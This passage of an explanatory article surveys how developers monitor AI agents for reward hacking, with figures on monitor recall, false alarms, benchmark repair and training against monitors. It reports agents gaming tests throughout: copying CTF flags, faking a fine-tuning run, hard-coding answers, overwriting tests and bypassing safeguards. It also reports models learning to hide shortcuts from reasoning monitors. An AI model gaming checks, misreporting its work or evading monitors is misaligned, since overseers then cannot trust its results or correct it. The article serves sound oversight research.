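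Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also tested new tools for detecting and blocking such actions, which stopped every case in the report. That test is necessary but weak, because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

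Moving an evaluation offline can change what it measures. Saved pages work well for questions about fixed documents, but they can't fully reproduce a site that changes, requires a login or responds to a form. An agent that does well on saved pages may still behave badly when a real site returns an unexpected error, which is how several of Anthropic's cases began.

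## What does monitoring transcripts catch?

Separating the grader from the agent blocks the exploits that the designer anticipated. Monitoring can find others, because the monitor reads what the agent did and judges whether it got its result legitimately. In published tests, the best monitors catch roughly 80% to 95% of exploits. But when cheating is rare, most of their flags can be false alarms, and a monitor becomes less reliable if developers train a model to avoid being flagged.

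*CTFusion* (2026) describes how reading logs exposed a way to cheat that nobody had known about. The researchers were testing agents on security exercises in which the agent proves that it broke into a practice system by submitting a hidden piece of text, the flag. A new version of one agent solved 24.07% of the exercises, while the original solved 12.59%. The researchers found this suspicious and read the logs, which contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it looked up a published solution. One agent installed a public software package that contained every flag in the benchmark. A list of forbidden actions written in advance would probably not have included installing that package.

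### What a monitor reads

A transcript can include the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran, its changes to files and its final output. An example from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, shows why checking only the final output may not be enough. An agent asked to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model skipped the training and made the "trained" model a link to the original one. A grader that measured only the script's speed and looked for a working model might have accepted this. The transcript, however, contained the command that created the link and a comment in which the agent explained the trick.

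Checking transcripts with fixed rules takes the least compute. The rules can search commands for network tools or detect a change to a test file, but they miss tricks that nobody anticipated and flag many harmless actions. A language model can judge whether an action was legitimate, and people can check the model's judgement, but they are too slow to read everything. Many developers therefore use all three in turn. *FrogNano* (2026) uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious runs, which a language model then judges. The model is told in its prompt that most of these runs are false positives and that its job is to discard those.

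NIST has several models score each transcript from 1 to 10 and reports cases with an average of at least 5. It found that the models scored more reliably when they also had the intended solution, since comparing the two makes a shortcut easier to recognise. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tests whether a monitor can identify the exact commands in which an agent cheated, which a person can check much faster than a whole transcript.

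Transcripts and finished code expose different exploits. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) audited 567 runs in which agents wrote programs for solving logic problems. One model read the transcripts and flagged four runs. A separate analysis of the code also flagged four, but only one run was on both lists, so either check alone would have missed three of the seven flagged runs. The researchers discarded and repeated all seven, and a second audit flagged none of the replacements.

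### How many exploits do monitors find?

A monitor's recall is the share of real exploits it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest runs it flags. Measuring either requires knowing, independently of the monitor, which runs were honest.

OpenAI's study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model during training on coding tasks. The researchers measured how often GPT-4o caught two kinds of exploit that worked on every task, one that ended the test program early and one that made it skip tests. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's reasoning and actions, but only 60% when it could read just the actions. The researchers already knew about both exploits, so these figures don't cover exploits that nobody had noticed.

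METR found that access to the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting this kind of cheating. Its best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, in a test where people had reviewed every run. METR suggests that reasoning added little because the exploit has to appear in the agent's code. Reasoning mattered much more for detecting deliberate underperformance, which may leave no trace in the code. The two results on cheating could both be right, since a single line that ends a test early is easier to overlook than a missing training run. METR's detection rate may also be too high, because it found the natural examples through odd scores, keyword searches and automatic classification. An exploit that left the score normal and used none of the keywords was therefore less likely to enter its collection, MALT.

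*EvilGenie* compared model judges with held-out tests on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The harness hid 30% of each problem's tests from the agents, up to a maximum of ten. Across three coding agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test:

- Seven had hard-coded answers or used a similar trick.
- Three used a rule of thumb that worked only on some inputs.
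- Four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

A failed hidden test was a fairly good sign of a bad solution, but some bad solutions didn't fail any. Three of Claude Code's rules of thumb passed every test, including the hidden ones. In other runs, Claude Code hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so a study that examined only passing programs would not have counted those runs.

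The best judges did better. GPT-5 read 308 submissions, about a dozen of which were exploits. It missed two exploits and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses and two of the false alarms came from nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers or contradict the instructions. People reviewed every run that any of the methods had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the true number of exploits could be higher and the judge's recall lower. The submissions were also short contest programs, and *ImpossibleBench* found that judges did much worse on large software projects.

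A monitor can also read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *hacktrace* (2026), one such detector caught 92% of shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 71% when agents could edit the tests. The shortcut labels came from rules and a model judge. An outside annotator who could not see the judge's labels checked a sample of 305 runs. The annotator agreed with the labels on all 40 hard-coded solutions where the tests were read-only, but on only 88% of one group of 25 where agents could edit the tests.

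#### Judges that agree with each other

Researchers often use a second model to check the first, but agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right, because both can make the same mistake, as two proof kernels can. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had two models judge each run. They agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a small human check, each model matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases. The two models agreed with each other in 23 of those cases, and matched the human label in 18 of the 23. The researchers had chosen these cases to investigate disagreements, so the models' overall accuracy is probably higher.

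People also disagree about how to classify runs. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and deliberate exploits. They agreed on 31, and the automatic judges matched them on all 31. That is a good result, but it excludes the eight runs that were hard enough for the two people to disagree.

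Much of the difficulty in monitoring transcripts is telling an exploit from an honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) gave identical records to a small model and a more capable Gemini model, and Gemini was better at telling exploits from failures. Gemini was also better at the underlying task, succeeding in nine of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for the small model. A monitor that can't work out how to solve a task will probably struggle to recognise an honest failure.

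### Is there anything in the reasoning to find?

A monitor can miss an exploit because it read badly, or because the reasoning contained no sign of the exploit. OpenAI built a set of tests for the second problem and released most of the data in April 2026 (Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). A model is "monitorable" to the extent that someone reading its output can predict particular facts about its behaviour. There are three kinds of test, and in each the researchers know the truth from the design, so people don't have to label the transcripts:

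- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the problem, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
- In process tests, every solution has to follow one of a few known paths, and the monitor has to identify the path.
- In outcome-property tests, the answer has a known property, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model made use of it.

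*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that intervention tests can't establish what caused any single answer. Suppose a model answers "B" 20% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. If the hint never makes the model switch away from B, it caused five in seven of the B answers given with the hint, and the model would have given the rest anyway. A transcript that ends in B without mentioning the hint might therefore be honest. Researchers discard problems where the intervention had almost no effect, because the differences there are mostly noise.

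The usual score multiplies recall by the share of honest cases that the monitor leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives this definition. A monitor with 90% recall and 2% false alarms scores

0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88,

and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's researchers found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the same tests and found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning. Length is therefore only a rough guide.

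### When most flags are false alarms

A monitor that scores 0.88 can still be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs cheat. With 90% recall, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 cheating runs. With 2% false alarms, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or 31%, are right. In general, if a share c of runs cheat, the share of flags that are right is

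c × recall / (c × recall + (1 − c) × false-alarm rate).

This has the same form as the formula for false acceptances in the first section. Here are the results for some of the monitors above:

| Monitor | Recall | False alarms | How researchers knew the truth | Right flags if 1% of runs cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best monitors in MALT | 80–90% | 5% | People reviewed every run in the test | 14–15% |
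| GPT-5 in EvilGenie | 83% | 1% | People reviewed the flagged runs | 46% |
| Internal-activity detector in hacktrace | 92% | 1% | Rules and a model judge, with a human audit | 48% |

According to *EvilGenie*, METR found that GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs, and that METR's monitor missed 16.7% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. At those rates, the monitor would correctly flag about 15 runs and wrongly flag about 35, so about 30% of its flags would be correct.

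The share of runs that cheat varies widely. NIST found cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs on Cybench, a set of security exercises, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five recent models in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. If 10% of runs cheat, 83% of the flags in the worked example are right. Test collections can make a monitor look better than it will be in use because they can contain a larger share of cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) has 517 transcripts, 268 of which contain an exploit, and 98% of the same monitor's flags would be right on that mixture.

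A second reader can remove many of the false alarms. If it kept 95% of the 90 correct flags and only 10% of the 198 false ones, about 105 flags would remain, and about 81% of them would be correct. People could easily check that many runs, but large companies have far more than 10,000 runs to monitor. OpenAI ran an internal monitor over tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 10,000 false alerts per ten million sessions.

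Nobody can read millions of unflagged sessions to find out what a monitor missed. OpenAI compared its monitor's alerts with problems employees had reported separately, and says the monitor had flagged every one. This check is useful, but employees can report only the problems they notice, which are probably also easier for a monitor to catch.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged transcript is to reject the result or repeat the run, which corrects the score but leaves the benchmark exploitable. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI use flags to repair the benchmark. They find out how the agent reached the protected information and make the smallest change that blocks it. They then replay the recorded exploit to confirm that it fails, and check that a legitimate solution still passes. Finally, they run fresh agents on the repaired task and audit any new passes.

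In the three case studies, replaying the old exploit was not enough to test a repair, because agents could still reach the same information by another route. After the final repairs, no new attempt reached that information, and the judges considered every new pass legitimate. Three cases are too few to establish how often such repairs work, but they are good evidence for running fresh agents as well as replaying old attacks.

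Benchmark repairs and models that cheat less can both lower scores. On the audit's SWE-bench Pro tasks, the judges found exploits in 73% of Claude Fable 5's passes and 11% of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions were not identical, so differences between the models may not account for the whole change.

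Monitoring finds a hole only after an agent has used it. Developers can look for holes earlier by having one agent attack a benchmark while another repairs it. Luo and colleagues cite a project that did this with 1,968 tasks and found that 16% were open to attack. On one benchmark, its repairs cut the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero. The two approaches work well together because attacking a benchmark reveals which exploits are possible, while monitoring reveals which ones agents actually use. Poolside repaired the leaks in four benchmarks before testing its own models, then had a judge and human reviewers look for anything that remained. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says they found no significant cheating.

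### Training against the monitor

During training, developers can also remove flagged runs from the data or subtract a penalty from their reward. With a penalty, the model can increase its reward either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the monitor misses. Reinforcement learning therefore searches for the monitor's mistakes as well as the original checker's.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measured this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing. When the cheating usually began, the model could honestly solve about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned an average of 1.55 points (0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5), while cheating earned 3.5.

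Now suppose that a monitor is right 90% of the time, makes its mistakes at random, and subtracts 3 points for each flag:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty earns more reward than cheating under simulated monitors of this kind, and they worked fairly well. But if recall falls below 75% and the false-alarm rate stays the same, cheating earns more. Real monitors also make systematic mistakes that the model can learn. Most runs with an ordinary judge or a detector of internal activity still ended in cheating, even though these monitors had been about as accurate as the simulated ones before training. In three of the runs with a judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same runs, so replacing the monitor afterwards would not have solved the problem.

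#### The Gemini 4 Argon finding

Penalties can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

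If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown an improvement while the cheating got worse. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run.

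For this reason, Google keeps its monitors' output out of the reward. The report, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls reasoning monitors one of its most effective techniques and says that Google avoids using their output as a training signal. Google instead uses their flags to repair training environments. As with held-out tests, this keeps the monitor's results from directly guiding the search, since the model earns no reward for avoiding a flag. Repairs still create a little indirect pressure, because developers fix the exploits that the monitor catches and leave those it misses.

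#### Evidence on the other side

A small amount of training against a monitor may do more good than harm. Baker and colleagues found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward initially made agents more capable and better behaved. With more training, the agents continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

OpenAI has also graded the reasoning of some models by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, its May 2026 report, found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised. OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading because it expects that enough of this pressure would eventually make reasoning less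 reliable.

Wong and colleagues improved their results by using a more capable judge, making it flag more readily, and training on easier problems. In a biography-writing task, an ordinary judge did not reduce invented facts, but the improved one brought them down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Easier problems helped even without a monitor, because the model could get more reward by solving them. On the easiest set, 60% of runs learned to cheat, compared with all runs on the hardest. When a detector monitored the model's internal activity, discarding flagged runs stopped the model from changing that activity to avoid detection, but some runs still found exploits the detector had never recognised.

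Given these results, including a monitor in the reward is a reasonable option when nobody can fix the loophole directly. But the model in these experiments wrote no reasoning, so the results provide no evidence that reasoning would stay readable. A developer who needs to rely on a model's reasoning later has good reason to keep that reasoning out of the reward.

### Searches that leave no reasoning

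Tree search and evolutionary search may leave nothing to read except the candidates and their scores. *EvilGenie* reports that GenProg, an early system that evolved program repairs, was given the task of sorting a list and returned an empty one, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. GenProg left no written plan to inspect, but anyone who looked at the output would have seen the problem at once.

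Reviewers can read a random sample of accepted candidates. If 5% are fake, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are fake, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. Reading the highest-scoring candidates also makes sense, because a search keeps those and builds on them. Reviewers still have to recognise a fake, which is easy when the candidate is an empty list but difficult when it is a long proof whose only fault is one redefined term.

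A sudden jump in the score helps reviewers decide when to look. Such a jump exposed the cheating in *CTFusion* and led LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers to discover that their model was exploiting the reward. Some jumps are real progress, so reviewers should read the new candidates before discarding them. An exploit that spreads slowly produces no jump, so only regular sampling is likely to find it.
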